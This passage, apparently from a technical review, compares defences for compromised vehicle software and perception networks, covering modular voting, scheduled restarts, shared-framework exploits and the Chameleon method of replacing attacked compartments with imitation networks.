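Scheduled restarts help under every assumption. For a single module, they cut the time spent compromised from half to about 9%. The benefit of voting is less certain. With scheduled restarts, three modules are better than one by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. Running the healthy and corrupted networks through a voter and counting the mistakes would resolve most of this uncertainty.

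Mendonça and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.823 for four modules without scheduled restarts and 0.935 for six modules with them. They changed the number of modules and the voting threshold along with the restarts, so the comparison does not show how much the restarts contributed.

### One exploit for all three modules

Voting works best when the modules fail independently. But in the 2025 sign experiment, all three networks ran on PyTorch 2.1.1, so they shared any flaw in that version.

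According to a slide by Machida, traditional N-version programming protects against software faults by using different development teams, programming languages and libraries, while the machine-learning version protects against prediction errors by using different learning algorithms, settings and input data.

The Petri net does not model a simultaneous compromise, and restarting one module at a time would fix it slowly. If all three modules were compromised at once and the mechanism restarted one at random every 300 seconds, restoring a healthy majority would take about ten minutes on average, and restoring all three would take 25. This assumes that no module crashes and that the attacker takes no further action.

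Running each module on a different framework would make a shared exploit less likely, but the modules might still share a GPU driver, an operating system or a graphics card. Separate chips would give better protection but cost more. Wen and colleagues did not measure the overhead of running several models, and suggest using fewer models or lower frame rates when computing power is limited.

### When the flaw survives the restart

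A restart leaves the programming mistake in place, so its value depends on how quickly the attacker can compromise the module again. Suppose a single module restarts every 300 seconds and the attacker needs 10 seconds to compromise it again. It would be compromised about 97% of the time, compared with about 9% in the published model. To keep it healthy half the time, the system would have to restart it every 20 seconds.

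Besides address randomisation, Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different network or framework at each restart. This is a stronger defence than randomisation because an exploit for PyTorch may not work on other software. But the car would need several networks that are all safe enough for driving, and an attacker with time to prepare could develop an exploit for each framework in the rotation. The driving simulations used only versions of YOLOv5, so they did not test a change of framework.

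Containment also depends on the voter and restart mechanism never failing. Wen and colleagues propose running both on a trusted hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath the operating system, such as the formally verified seL4. This would protect them from a compromised operating system, but it would not guarantee that the voter's rules are right. A voter for object detectors also has a harder task than one for traffic signs, because it has to match boxes from three lists and decide which ones describe the same object. The restart mechanism is an especially attractive target because it can stop and replace every module.

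### Replacing the vulnerable code instead

In *Chameleon*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) criticise both voting and scheduled restarts. They argue that identical copies of a program share the same flaws, and that a rebooted component is as easy to exploit as before. Different versions of the program may survive an attack, but running several at once uses a lot of a small computer's resources. They propose instead that the system stop using the vulnerable code after an attack.

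Chameleon divides the software of a drone or small robotic vehicle into 12 to 26 compartments, each responsible for a task. Before the vehicle is used, a separate small neural network is trained to imitate each compartment, using inputs and outputs recorded over more than 100 trips. While the vehicle is moving, a monitor checks for unexpected jumps in the program and forbidden writes to memory. If it detects an attack, it switches off the affected compartment and uses the imitation for the rest of the trip. The imitation accepts only a fixed number of numerical values, so an oversized message that overflowed a buffer in the original code is unlikely to overflow one in the imitation.

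The researchers tested this on simulated vehicles with a buffer overflow that they had added to the software. They counted a trip as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination:

| Response to the attack | Average distance from the destination | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5 of 5 |
| Gecko, an earlier method that returns fixed default values | 48.2 m | 0 of 5 |
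| No recovery | 271 m | 0 of 5 |

On three real vehicles, Chameleon used 8.5% more processor time on average. The researchers did not carry out the full attack and recovery on these vehicles, for safety reasons.

This approach solves the problem of flaws that survive a restart, but it depends on detecting the attack. Voting can mask a wrong answer even if no one has detected the attack. Salehi and Pattabiraman also exclude hardware corruption and attacks that change only data, so their method does not cover bit-flips in a network's weights or an attacker who overwrites them.

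Chameleon would be difficult to apply directly to a car's perception network. The software compartments it imitated had on average between 17 and 36 inputs, depending on the vehicle software, whereas a camera frame has over a million pixels. An error of several metres is acceptable for a drone that navigates by satellite but would put a car in the wrong lane. Chameleon might be better suited to smaller parts of a car's software, such as code that processes simple sensor readings, with voting reserved for the large networks.
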